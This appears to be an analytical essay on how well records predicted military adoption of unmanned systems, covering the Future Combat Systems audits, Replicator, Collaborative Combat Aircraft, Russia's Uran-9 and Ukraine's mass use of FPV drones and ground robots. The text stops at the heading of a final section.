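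DVIDS's *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* summarises a later edition of the roadmap, which called for unmanned systems to become programmes of record, meaning programmes with their own approved requirement and budget line. Units had by then used drones in combat for years, so the request is more useful for forecasting routine use than for forecasting fielding. It is decent evidence that the military would keep the drones after the wars for which it had adopted them.

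### How fast armed drones would spread

By 2013 other states and some armed groups had started to build drone forces, and scholars disagreed about how far these would spread. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2016) argued that fears of this spread were exaggerated, because developing an advanced weapon requires laboratories, test ranges, factories and experience that a state cannot buy off the shelf. They added that using it well also requires people, procedures and infrastructure, such as communications links and intelligence staff. They found that even the United States, Britain, France and Germany had struggled to produce or adopt surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive on it.

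*Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, uses data from 1994 to 2019 to examine which states sought and obtained armed drones. It attributes much of the pattern to supply. The United States restricted its drone exports, partly under an international agreement on missile technology that China had not joined. After China entered the market around 2011, non-democracies became more likely than democracies to pursue and acquire armed drones. States that bought from China did not need the factories that Gilli and Gilli had described.

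Acquisitions since then mostly support Horowitz and his colleagues. Only a handful of states had armed drones in 2010, and dozens have them now. Turkey's Baykar says it has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries. Loitering munitions, which Gilli and Gilli had classed as difficult, have also spread widely, and Iran became a major supplier despite decades of sanctions.

Their argument holds up better for expensive systems. Very few states have built a stealthy unmanned combat aircraft, and the American J-UCAS program illustrates why. The argument also holds up better for adoption than for purchase. Jordan put its Chinese CH-4 drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them, and that year American inspectors reported that just one of Iraq's CH-4s was fully fit for missions. A dataset of acquisitions would count both countries as owners. The two studies partly address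 different questions, and a forecaster needs the answers to both. Export records are useful for predicting which states will have a drone, but much less so for predicting which will still be flying it five years later.

### Replicator's thousands

The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 and gave itself two years to field thousands of autonomous systems. The plan drew public doubts from the start. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that it faced immense technological and personnel challenges.

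The contracts looked more encouraging. In February 2024 the Pentagon still aimed to field systems over the next 18 months, according to *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next* (Albon, 2024). Six months later it had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts, according to *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024). Yet by January 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) was questioning whether the effort would last. A former defence official said the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems at the deadline. The number of contracts had correctly indicated that some systems would arrive, but was little help in predicting how many.

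Larger numbers came later and through other offices. According to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), the first American squadron of one-way attack drones, sent to the Middle East, was announced in December 2025. Its drone, called LUCAS, is based on the design of Iran's Shahed.

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" to its Middle East command that year, for about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these were systems for defending against drones. The rest, about one item in 18, were some 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 vessels for use on or under the water.

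Those 1,400 would not have met Replicator's promise of thousands even if they had arrived on time, although other commands may have received more. The one-way drones would not count towards the goal set in 2000 either, because they cannot be recovered. Still, they went to a command with forces in the field, which is much stronger evidence of adoption than a contract. Other measures also suggest adoption. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports plans to buy about 60,000 small drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new headquarters for drone operations, announced in September. If the new command acquires trained staff and a regular budget, that will be better evidence of adoption than another delivery total.

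### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The programme closest to what Congress wanted in 2000 is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an unmanned jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It has already got further than J-UCAS did. In June 2026 the Air Force cleared the first CCAs for production, with contracts for General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). The first aircraft from Anduril's Ohio plant had left the production line by the end of July (Ryan 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In October General Atomics brought in a Boeing subsidiary to help it meet demand, a sign that the company expects large orders (Trevithick 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*).

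Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, intends to have at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The aircraft are now between trial and fielding, and an Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada is using them in exercises and working out how they will fit into the fleet. Firms other than the airframe makers supply the mission autonomy software, and the portable ground-control system is a separate programme, so a delay in either could keep finished airframes out of service.

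The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to begin buying CCAs in fiscal year 2027. At the original target price of about $30 million each, that would pay for about 33 aircraft. The money could buy more if officials are right that the price is coming in lower, or fewer if part of it goes on spares and support. Reaching 500 by 2032 means buying something like 100 a year, so the annual purchase would have to triple quite soon. The requests for 2028 and 2029 will show whether the Air Force plans to do that.

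Congress and the Pentagon missed all three dated targets whose deadlines have passed, which were for deep-strike aircraft, ground vehicles and Replicator. Three well-known failures are not a proper base rate, and none of those targets had two production lines open six years before the deadline. Some CCAs will probably reach ordinary squadrons by 2032, but it looks considerably less likely that 500 will. Meink expects the Air Force to deploy 100 Massed Modular Aircraft, the planned replacement for the Reaper, by 2029, which will be an earlier test of whether official targets are met.

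## Network-centric warfare and the Future Combat Systems

Congress's goal for unmanned ground vehicles depended on one Army programme, the Future Combat Systems (FCS), which the Army cancelled in 2009. Until then, most public records suggested that brigades would get it. The Army had built its ideas about future war around FCS, Congress funded it year after year, Boeing led the contractors, and the Army was running experiments with early equipment. These four records agreed, but they all followed from one decision by the Army's leaders, so their agreement was weak evidence that the equipment would work.

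### Replacing mass with information

FCS drew heavily on an idea from the Navy. In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka published an article on what they called network-centric warfare. They argued that a force could gain more by linking its ships, aircraft and troops than by improving each of them separately. *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply from the same year by Hammes, a Marine colonel, describes their plan as three connected grids. A sensor grid finds the enemy, a command-and-control grid turns the sensor data into decisions, and an engagement grid acts on them with precision weapons.

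The Navy was already trying network-centric warfare on a small scale with its Cooperative Engagement Capability, which shares radar data among ships and aircraft. A ship with the system can fire at a target that only another ship's radar has detected. Commanders can then keep their units far apart and still concentrate their fire on one place. *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) calls this massing effects instead of forces.

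Cebrowski and Garstka also expected the network to make a force faster. Units that have the same information and know their commander's intent can coordinate without waiting for orders, which the two men called self-synchronization. A force that decides quickly enough might also "lock out" its enemy by removing every alternative before the enemy can use it. They took the term "lock out" from business, where they thought firms with better information systems had shut out competitors.

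They also borrowed Metcalfe's law, which holds that the power of a network grows with the square of the number of its members. Ten linked units form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Hammes suspected that a network's complexity would grow even faster, with the cube of the number, and that reliability would fall as complexity rose. Neither rule was based on measurements of an army at war. Alberts and colleagues described the concept in 1999 as "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality", and openly acknowledged how little evidence there was.

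### From an article to an Army programme

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, made the idea official about two years after the article. *Joint Vision 2020*, their guidance for all the services, described information superiority as a key enabler of change and proposed a "global information grid" to connect the force. Their chairman, General Henry Shelton, expected the grid to allow "massed effects instead of massed forces".

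The guidance was good evidence of what American commanders wanted, but nobody could have scored it as a forecast, because it listed no systems to buy and the Joint Chiefs said 2020 was a general focus for analysis, not a deadline. They also warned that better information does not automatically lead to better decisions, which require suitable organisation, training and doctrine.

The Army turned the general idea into a specific plan, FCS, to solve a long-standing problem. Its heavy units had enough firepower but took too long to reach a war, while its light units arrived quickly but lacked firepower. FCS was supposed to provide vehicles light enough to transport by air and deadly enough to win. Their crews would rely less on thick armour and more on finding and hitting the enemy first. The Army's slogan was to see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively.

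GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) put the cost of the Future Combat Systems (FCS) at $108 billion for 18 manned and unmanned ground vehicles, aircraft, sensors and munitions on one network. Eight types of manned vehicle would replace the Army's tanks, infantry carriers and self-propelled howitzers. The plan also included four classes of drone, several unmanned ground vehicles and an attack missile. The Army expected its first usable FCS units in fiscal year 2015 and full capability in 2017, and planned to equip 15 brigades eventually.

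These plans were far more specific than *Joint Vision 2020*. They named the equipment, the number of brigades and the dates, and the Army had a budget and a lead contractor to carry them out.

### What critics and auditors published before the cancellation

Doubts about network-centric warfare were published well before the Army started developing FCS in May 2003. Kamradt and MacDonald (1998), in *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, predicted that the effect on the Navy by 2010 was "unlikely to be extreme". They thought the Navy was already more networked than enthusiasts admitted, and that connecting new systems to each other and to old ones would be slow and expensive. They also expected communications capacity to remain short for small moving units and software costs to climb steeply as programs grew. Their warning about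 integration, though written about ships, applied at least as strongly to an army brigade with hundreds of vehicles.

Hammes raised a different objection, arguing that an enemy who defeats one of the three grids defeats the whole system. He cited Mogadishu in 1993, where Somali fighters hid from American sensors by mixing with civilians. His argument concerns whether a networked force would win, and is less useful for predicting whether an army will buy the network, since armies sometimes field equipment that serves them badly.

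The most useful warnings came from GAO:

| Published | Main findings on FCS |
|---|---|
| March 2005 | The Army had already restructured the programme, 14 months after development began |
| March 2006 | No critical technology was mature enough at the start; about 90,000 requirements were still undefined; the estimated cost was $160.7 billion |
| March 2009 | Some critical technologies were still immature; the network was largely unproven; the Army had spent about 60 per cent of the development money |

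GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) contains the clearest evidence that FCS would not be fielded on time. None of the 49 critical technologies FCS depended on had reached the maturity that Pentagon policy recommended when development began. The auditors tracked when each would reach technology readiness level 6, at which engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. Level 6 is two levels below the standard Kott and Perconti used to score the forecasts of the 1990s.

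The Army also had not finished deciding what to build. It had agreed on about 11,500 requirements for how an FCS unit should work as a whole, but still had to define roughly 90,000 more for the individual systems. GAO expected that work to last until 2008, five years after development began. In July 2004 the Army added four years to the schedule and restored four systems it had earlier left unfunded. By 2009 it had cut the number of systems from 18 to 14, but the estimated cost was still $159 billion.

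FCS also depended on 52 other programmes, including a new family of military radios that was in serious trouble. GAO considered all of them essential for FCS to perform as intended. If each programme had an independent 98 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 52 would do so was about 35 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it was about 7 per cent. The real delays were surely not independent, and the Army might have managed without a few of the programmes, but a forecaster should still have expected trouble.

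The schedule also made the budget a poor guide. The Army planned its critical design review, the main check that a design is ready to build, for the seventh year of a nine-year development. GAO calculated in *Decisions Needed to Shape Army's Combat Systems for the Future* (2009) that the Army would have asked Congress for more than $50 billion by the time of the production decision in 2013. It would have asked for part of the production money before it had most of the prototypes or key test results. Budgets therefore rose according to the schedule, and would have risen in much the same way whether or not the vehicles worked.

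A programme can still enter service after critical audits. GAO spent years criticising the F-35 fighter for starting production before development was finished, but American squadrons now fly hundreds of them. The F-35 programme had begun with a demonstrator aircraft that flew, though, whereas FCS entered development with no mature critical technologies.

By March 2006, an analyst had good reason to doubt that the Army would have FCS brigades in 2015. The outright cancellation three years later was harder to foresee. The auditors recommended a review at which the Pentagon could stop the programme, and the Pentagon refused to limit its commitment in the meantime.

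### Four records and one decision

After the cancellation, the Army asked RAND to find out what had gone wrong. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) traces many of the problems to wargames the Army held before the programme began. The Army had designed the games to expose problems in its ideas, but came to treat them as proof that the ideas worked. The ideas became requirements before anyone had shown they were technically possible. The report describes the Army's concepts in this period as "monolithic and without alternatives".

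The weight limit on the manned vehicles shows how this happened. The Army wanted each vehicle to weigh less than 20 tons and fit inside a C-130, a medium-sized transport aircraft. The limit began partly as a way to make designers think about light vehicles, and experts warned that it was too close to the most a C-130 can carry. The Army still made the weight limit and the C-130 fit the only requirements that designers could not trade away. Officials had also promised Congress and the public that units would deploy within 96 hours, which made these requirements harder to relax.

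The Army made one optimistic engineering assumption about the light, air-portable vehicle and repeated it in its concept of war, its formal requirements, its budget requests and its contractors' designs. An analyst who found the vehicle in all four could have mistaken them for independent sources that confirmed one another. RAND found that the requirements for this vehicle and for instant battlefield intelligence were the two most important in the programme and had the weakest technical support.

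Boeing's progress reports were not an independent check on the program. As "lead systems integrator", Boeing helped the Army define the requirements against which progress was judged and choose the main subcontractors, and it also supplied two important software subsystems. The experiments were also weak evidence of progress, because GAO found in 2009 that the Army relied heavily on models and simulations and had demonstrated only limited prototypes on a small scale. The Army planned a demonstration that year to support the early release of some equipment, but some of the items would be stand-ins or preliminary designs.

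An analyst can detect this kind of dependence by imagining that the technology will fail and asking which records would look different. If the Army's leaders sincerely believed in a vehicle that could not work, their staff would still write doctrine for it, Congress would probably still pay, and Boeing would still sign the contract. The annual budgets were evidence of political support, since Congress could have refused the money. But an analyst should have treated the records mainly as evidence that the Army wanted FCS, and as almost no evidence that a 20-ton vehicle could survive a battle.

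The audits came closer to independent evidence. GAO used the Army's documents and interviewed its officials, so it would have repeated some of their mistakes. But the auditors worked for Congress and had no career or contract at stake in the programme. Some of their most damaging figures came from the Army's assessments, and Army officials had no reason to understate how mature their technology was.

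Strong support from senior leaders makes the records less independent of one another. The Army's chief of staff set an aggressive timetable for FCS, and in 2001 the Army halved the time for working out its concepts and requirements. RAND found that senior support got a very large programme started quickly, but made it harder to change course when problems appeared. When a powerful sponsor backs a system, doctrine, money and contracts tend to appear together. An outside analyst will see several records suddenly agree and may become confident as a result, although the records are least independent at that point.

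### How often the Army cancels major programmes

FCS was one of many large Army programmes that never reached units. The Army had cancelled the Crusader howitzer in 2002 and the Comanche helicopter in 2004, each after years of work. In 2010 it asked Gilbert Decker, a former head of Army acquisition, and Louis Wagner, a retired general, to examine how it bought equipment. Their panel counted 22 major programmes that the Army had cancelled since 1990, roughly one a year.

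Turning that count into a base rate requires the number of programmes that could have been cancelled. If the Army had 50 major programmes over those two decades, it cancelled 44 per cent of them, and if it had 80, it cancelled about 28 per cent. The rate depends on when a programme counts as "major" and on how to treat those still running in 2010. Under either assumption, a programme with a contract and a line in the budget still had a considerable risk of cancellation.

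The panel also found that, from 2004, more than a third of the Army's annual spending on development and testing went to programmes it later cancelled. This share seems a better guide to very expensive programmes because it gives them more weight. But FCS accounts for much of the money, so using the figure to judge FCS would be circular. An analyst in 2003 could have used only the earlier cancellations, such as Crusader.

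A reasonable forecast in 2003 might have started with a cancellation risk of about one in three and then raised it considerably, because FCS was much more ambitious than a typical programme. A programme can also miss its fielding date without being cancelled. If the Army had kept FCS but reduced it to a few vehicles and delivered them ten years late, a forecast of 15 brigades would still have been wrong.

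### Was the forecast early or wrong?

Some supporters of network-centric warfare think the theory was right but the Pentagon applied it badly. Gunderson (2009) argues in *Network-Centric Warfare (NCW)* that American forces cut themselves off from the public internet and bought equipment too slowly, while al-Qaeda used cheap commercial technology to act much as Cebrowski had proposed. He concedes that one of the theory's predictions failed. Networks were supposed to reduce the confusion of war, but people instead received more data than they could process. RAND also judged the Army's intent "largely correct" and blamed the execution.

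Defences like these are difficult to test, because supporters can blame any failure on the execution and count any success as proof of the theory. To tell whether a forecast was early or wrong, an analyst has to decide beforehand what would count as each. It was early if an army later fields a system that does the same job by the same means, once a known obstacle has gone. It was wrong if later designers abandon the assumption the system depended on, or if the obstacle disappears and still nobody wants the system. The forecast also needs a time limit. Under the 30 per cent rule that Fye's team used, the Army's 2004 plan for FCS units in 2015 would have counted as a success if the units had arrived between about 2012 and 2018, but no FCS brigade existed in that period.

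One part of the forecast, a shared electronic picture of the battlefield, came true early, though largely outside FCS. *History of the Future* contrasts the cancelled FCS with two products of an earlier Army modernisation effort that proved effective in combat, Blue Force Tracker and a battle-command system called FBCB2. Both show crews where friendly units are on a digital map, and the Army could add them to vehicles it already owned. As with the armed Predator, adding to existing equipment worked better than starting afresh. The wider aim of connecting sensors to weapons has also continued in software such as Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system.

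FCS included an autonomous navigation system, made up of sensors, processors and software, that would let ground vehicles partly drive themselves over rough country. It outlived the rest of the programme because the Army planned to put it on a new robotic vehicle that could help against roadside bombs. According to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army’s Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), the contractor had finished about 90 per cent of the hardware and 75 per cent of the software when the Army cancelled the system in 2011. The contractor had also shown, on nine different vehicles, that the system could avoid obstacles and follow a lead vehicle.

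Those percentages made the system look closer to service than it was. The unfinished software covered the hardest tasks, such as driving at higher speeds and safely following a soldier on foot. The system had never gone through independent operational testing. Although FCS no longer existed, the contractor was still building the system to the original FCS requirements, which included enough sensors to drive backwards as fast as forwards.

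A team of robotics experts compared the FCS self-driving system with six others, including Google's driverless car, and concluded that its basic navigation was not unique. The team found the system better prepared for combat and rough ground than some of the others, but saw no case for further investment. The Pentagon had never approved a formal requirement for such a vehicle. Commanders in the field had asked for robots to deal with bombs, but the Pentagon gave other needs a higher priority. The FCS planners were early to pursue self-driving technology, which civilian firms were also developing, but they wrongly assumed that the Army would want their version enough to keep paying for it.

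By early 2011 the Army had dropped other pieces of FCS that it had hoped to issue early to existing infantry brigades: the missile launcher, the ground sensors and the smallest drone. The small ground robot had a better claim to success. Soldiers in Iraq were already using a closely related robot, the PackBot, against roadside bombs, though they had received it without waiting for an FCS brigade.

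The evidence counts most against the central assumption, that better information could replace heavy armour. When Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the FCS vehicles, he objected that relying on information to make up for thinner armour ignored what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army then began work on a successor, the Ground Combat Vehicle, and dropped the requirement that it fit in a C-130. The designs weighed more than twice the old 20-ton limit, and the Army cancelled it in 2014.

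The closest thing to a field test was the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle of about 19 tons that the Army bought as a stopgap until FCS arrived. Stryker brigades went to Iraq in 2003 with digital maps and good communications, so they had both light vehicles and a working network. The Army fitted the vehicles with metal cages against rocket-propelled grenades, and later redesigned the hull to protect crews from bombs under the road.

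## Combat robots and small drones in the war in Ukraine

The US Army cancelled the FCS vehicles before any of them reached a battle, but Russia built its ground robots and then went to war. Before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had shown at least 13 models and sent the best known of them into its Zapad-2021 exercise. Almost none of them has appeared at the front. Meanwhile, volunteers on both sides helped turn small hobby drones into weapons, and by 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties. An analyst who relied on Russian exercise reports could have overestimated the role of ground robots and underestimated that of small drones.

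### The Uran-9 before the war

The Uran-9 looks like a small tank without a crew. Operators control it by radio from a command vehicle. It carries a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and flamethrowers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) reports that Russia unveiled it in 2016 as a breakthrough.

Russia said in 2018 that it had used the Uran-9 robot in Syria. SOFREP, an American military news site, doubted this because outside observers had often seen the Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, in Syria but had seen no trace of the Uran-9. SOFREP also noted that Russia wanted publicity for the Uran-9 to help sell it abroad.

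The best evidence that the trial took place is an April 2018 talk in St Petersburg in which A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described its failures. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* summarises the talk. Operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They could not use the sights to identify targets beyond two kilometres, the running gear needed frequent repairs, and the robot had to stop before it could fire. Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots could not yet do their job in a conventional battle.

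Official announcements still grew more confident. In January 2019 the head of the manufacturer, Kalashnikov, said that the army had adopted the Uran-9, according to Task & Purpose. In April 2021 the defence ministry promised a first unit of 20 robots, according to Defense Mirror's *All-Robot Russian Military Unit to be Established Soon* (2021). That September the state news agency TASS (2021) cited the ministry as saying that Uran-9s had joined the regular ranks for the first time at the Zapad-2021 exercise and destroyed mock troops and vehicles three to five kilometres away. TASS also quoted Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, as saying that remote-controlled Platforma-M robots had "performed quite well" against enemy troops in a mock town.

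Two weeks after the exercise, the commander of Russia's ground forces told the army newspaper that the Uran-9 would enter service during 2022 and that large trials that year would help decide how many to buy (Cranny-Evans, 2021). The army had "adopted" the robot in January 2019, but it had still not entered service in October 2021. Kalashnikov's head may have used "adopted" to mean only that the army had formally approved the design. The commander's remark about the undecided purchase was better evidence than the exercise, because it showed that the Uran-9 was still at the trial stage.

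The exercise report is also hard to reconcile with the Syrian trial. The robot's sights reached two kilometres in 2018, but the report describes it hitting targets at three to five kilometres in 2021. Engineers may have improved the sights, other troops may have found the targets, or the organisers may have known where the targets stood. Mönch's *Extensive Trials During ZAPAD-21* (2021) adds that operators worked from 1.5 kilometres away, compared with 300 to 500 metres in Syria. The longer distance does not necessarily show progress, because the Syrian figure came from a built-up area and radio carries much further over an open training ground.

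### What appeared in Ukraine

In *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, Bendett (2024) found from Russian media and social media that the Uran-9 and five other large or medium-sized robots that the Russian defence ministry had tested had still not appeared in Ukraine by May 2024. Observers had seen a Platforma-M once, in May 2023. Russian state media had announced a combat test of another robot, the Marker, early that year, but Bendett found no sign of any results. Russia did use the Uran-6, to clear mines in areas that troops had already secured against attack. Two years after Bendett's paper, Ukrainska Pravda reported that the Uran-9 and several other robots had disappeared from view.

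Of the four robots in the Zapad-2021 reports (the Uran-9, the Nerekhta, the Platforma-M and the Uran-6), only the Uran-6 went on to do its intended job in Ukraine. It was also the only one of the 13 pre-war models on Bendett's list that he could identify as having done so. Russia might have kept a few others away from cameras, but both armies eagerly film destroyed equipment, and a robot the size of a small tank would be hard to hide for four years. The Uran-6 was the least futuristic of the four. Its designers had based it on a Croatian machine, and it had already worked well in Nagorno-Karabakh.

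Loose wording made the mistake easier to make. Chatham House, a British think tank, wrote in a 2021 assessment that Russian firms had "manufactured, tested and fielded" the Uran-9 and ten other models. Bendett, who contributed to that assessment, later described the same machines as demonstrators made in very small numbers, many of them single prototypes. "Fielded" here seems to have meant taken outdoors rather than issued to troops.

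The ground robots now in use are smaller and come from other sources. In 2023 Russian troops experimented with modified Chinese machines for carrying supplies and casualties. In 2024 they began to receive the Kurier, a low tracked carrier that volunteers designed and a company now makes in quantity. Bendett gives its basic price as about $11,000, compared with a reported $70,000 for the Platforma-M.

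Ukraine uses ground robots on a larger scale. Inside Unmanned Systems' *War of the Robots* suggests that they were first prominent in the battle of Avdiivka, which began in October 2023. Ukraine supplied its forces with 15,000 in 2025 and planned 25,000 more for the first half of 2026, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the army's Delta software logged 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August.

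*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues), from the start of 2026, called Ukraine's ground robots experimental, largely on the basis of interviews from late 2025. That description may still hold for assaults. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that robots are much better suited to resupply, evacuation and mine work than to the infantry's job. But the description is out of date for supply, where units run 25,000 missions a month and use robots routinely.

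### How the exercises misled

In the Russian exercises reviewed in *To Robot or Not to Robot* (Bendett, 2022), drones always found their opponents and passed on the coordinates for artillery or aircraft to strike. Troops playing the enemy seldom used countermeasures, and Russian media often called them "saboteurs" instead of soldiers. The American services, by contrast, keep opposing forces whose job is to beat the unit under test, and their successes are discussed publicly. Russia's Zapad-2021 exercise did include advanced counter-drone equipment, but Bendett thinks its use was probably scripted too.

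Scripted exercises leave out the conditions that determine whether a robot is useful in combat. Russia's defence ministry tested most of its ground robots where nothing could destroy them, and it never explained publicly how units would protect, recover or replace them. Twenty Uran-9s with specially trained operators could get through a week of manoeuvres with engineers nearby, but equipping ordinary brigades would have required spare parts, mechanics and a willingness to lose expensive machines every day.

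Publicity mattered as well. Ukrainska Pravda describes Russia's pre-war robots as largely a propaganda tool for an "army of the future". A Ukrainian newspaper has reason to dismiss Russian weapons, but the export campaign also suggests a publicity motive, since foreign buyers like to see a weapon in service with the seller's own military.

Even so, Zapad-2021 was a good guide to some of the equipment Russia would use. Reports on the exercise also featured the Orlan-10, a small reconnaissance aircraft that became central to how Russia finds targets in Ukraine. Bendett cites cases like this to argue that Western analysts had understood Russia's commitment to unmanned systems fairly well. Troops had practised more widely with the Orlan-10 than with the Uran-9, since ground, airborne, marine and intelligence troops had all trained with drones before the war. But the exercises were a better guide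 to which equipment Russia would use than to how well it would perform. Russia lost many drones early on, and Bendett suspects that crews had trained against opponents like those in Syria rather than against Ukraine's air defences.

### What an informative report contains

Reports of repeated use by ordinary units are more informative than reports of a single mission. In July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd Brigade used an unmanned boat to land a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The brigade considers this probably the first mission of its kind, but it shows only that such a landing can be done once. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) compares it with the work of the 3rd Assault Brigade, where about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. That brigade's robots moved 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons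 a month a year later. Deliveries on that scale are unlikely to be staged for show, and they require mechanics, batteries and trained operators.

Admitted failures help for a similar reason. Bidochko describes the rescue of a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Six robots were lost on the way to him, and the seventh brought him out. A reader learns from this that robots often fail and that the unit had at least seven available for the rescue.

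Internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda list problems with ground robots: overheating, electronic faults, poor movement in rain, and bad cameras and batteries. One document puts the average distance a robot covers at three kilometres a week, which suggests light work behind the lines. Russian propagandists claim that thousands of Kuriers have gone to dozens of units. Both the claim and the distance figure could be true, but the weekly distance is better evidence of adoption.

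Counts of enemy losses vary widely between sources, so they are a weak check on how much each side uses robots. By May 2026 Oryx, a group that counts destroyed equipment from photographs and videos, had recorded 69 Russian ground robots and 247 Ukrainian ones. Ukrainian officials claimed to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, while the General Staff's tally for the whole war was 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger number may include robots that Ukraine hit but did not destroy. Oryx's figures are a minimum, but their ratio is probably more useful than either total because it supports the view that Ukraine was using robots more heavily than Russia in the spring.

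A system that passes every other test can still fail under electronic interference. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a mature American guided artillery shell in regular service, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent during Ukraine's 2023 offensive. An exercise report that doesn't mention jamming therefore leaves out something that can reduce performance by more than nine-tenths. Interference also limits how many drones can fly together. Ukrainian units with swarm software usually fly three to eight at a time, partly because links are unreliable and networks clog, while the Chinese university test shown on television in January 2026 put 200 under one operator.

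### How attack drones arrived

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, fast quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles showing its camera feed. The pilot can fly a drone carrying an explosive charge through a doorway or into the hatch of a tank.

Before the war, official plans favoured larger machines. Ukraine had bought Turkish TB2s, which are much larger armed drones, and produced very few drones itself. Bendett lists the Okhotnik (an unmanned combat aircraft), the Marker and a deep-diving submarine robot among Russia's more advanced projects. The Zapad-2021 exercise featured the Orlan-10 and two larger drones, the Forpost and the Orion. According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Ukraine's armed forces had no formal specialisation for drone operators.

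Soldiers and civilians led Ukraine's early adoption of small drones. Ukrainians had used consumer quadcopters, mostly from the Chinese firm DJI, for military purposes since 2014. In spring 2022, Ukrainian units used them to spot Russian columns eight to ten kilometres away, and troops soon modified them to carry small munitions. Charities such as Come Back Alive and the Prytula Foundation raised money for equipment, and civil society groups trained very large numbers of personnel. FPV drones that could strike directly appeared in early 2023. Chinese motors, batteries, magnets and chips made these drones possible, and both armies still depend on those parts.

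Production then grew about 900-fold in three years:

| Period | Ukrainian drones |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 a year, from seven companies |
| 2024 | More than 2 million FPV drones |
| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV drones, from more than 500 companies |

The first and last rows come from Molloy and the middle one from Kostiuk and colleagues. Drone use clearly rose, but the figures for it are less reliable. Molloy estimates that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. The 2024 figure would mean that Ukraine used only about 120,000 of the 2 million drones it made that year, so it probably describes the start of the year or a narrower category.

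State contracts became large only after the drones had proved effective. Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 under contracts run by its procurement agency. These drones trail a thin cable, so jammers have no radio signal to attack. By April 2026, the military had received a further number equal to more than 92 per cent of the 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Yet Ukrainians had been experimenting with the cable since 2022. Organisational changes followed a similar pattern, with Ukraine creating job categories for drone operators and then, in 2024, a separate branch called the Unmanned Systems Forces.

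Russia went through much the same sequence. From mid-2022, volunteer groups bought DJI drones and assembled FPVs for particular units, raising the money on Telegram. In April 2024 President Putin said the defence ministry did not have time to keep track of all the volunteer projects, and a month later he called for the army to adopt the best of them quickly. Russia planned to have 165,500 people in its drone forces by the end of 2026.

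Fundraising appeals are a better early sign than their amateur look suggests. An appeal often names a unit and the item it wants, and the people asking expect to use it within weeks. Someone who followed these appeals through 2022 and early 2023 might have had about a year's warning before drone output reached the millions. The appeals would also have produced false positives, since volunteers tried many designs and soldiers discarded the ones that didn't work. Nobody seems to have counted these false positives. Component imports are even harder to interpret, because the same motor can go into a camera drone or a weapon.

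Military writing mostly lagged behind practice, but it was still of some use. In March 2023 a Russian defence ministry journal, *Military Thought*, published an article that recommended lightly armoured supply robots because crewed vehicles were suffering heavy losses on the way to the front. Troops were already trying out such robots, but the article appeared about a year before the mass-produced Kurier. An essay about a problem that units already have is probably better evidence of what they will receive than one about how future wars should look.

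### Were the drones foreseeable?

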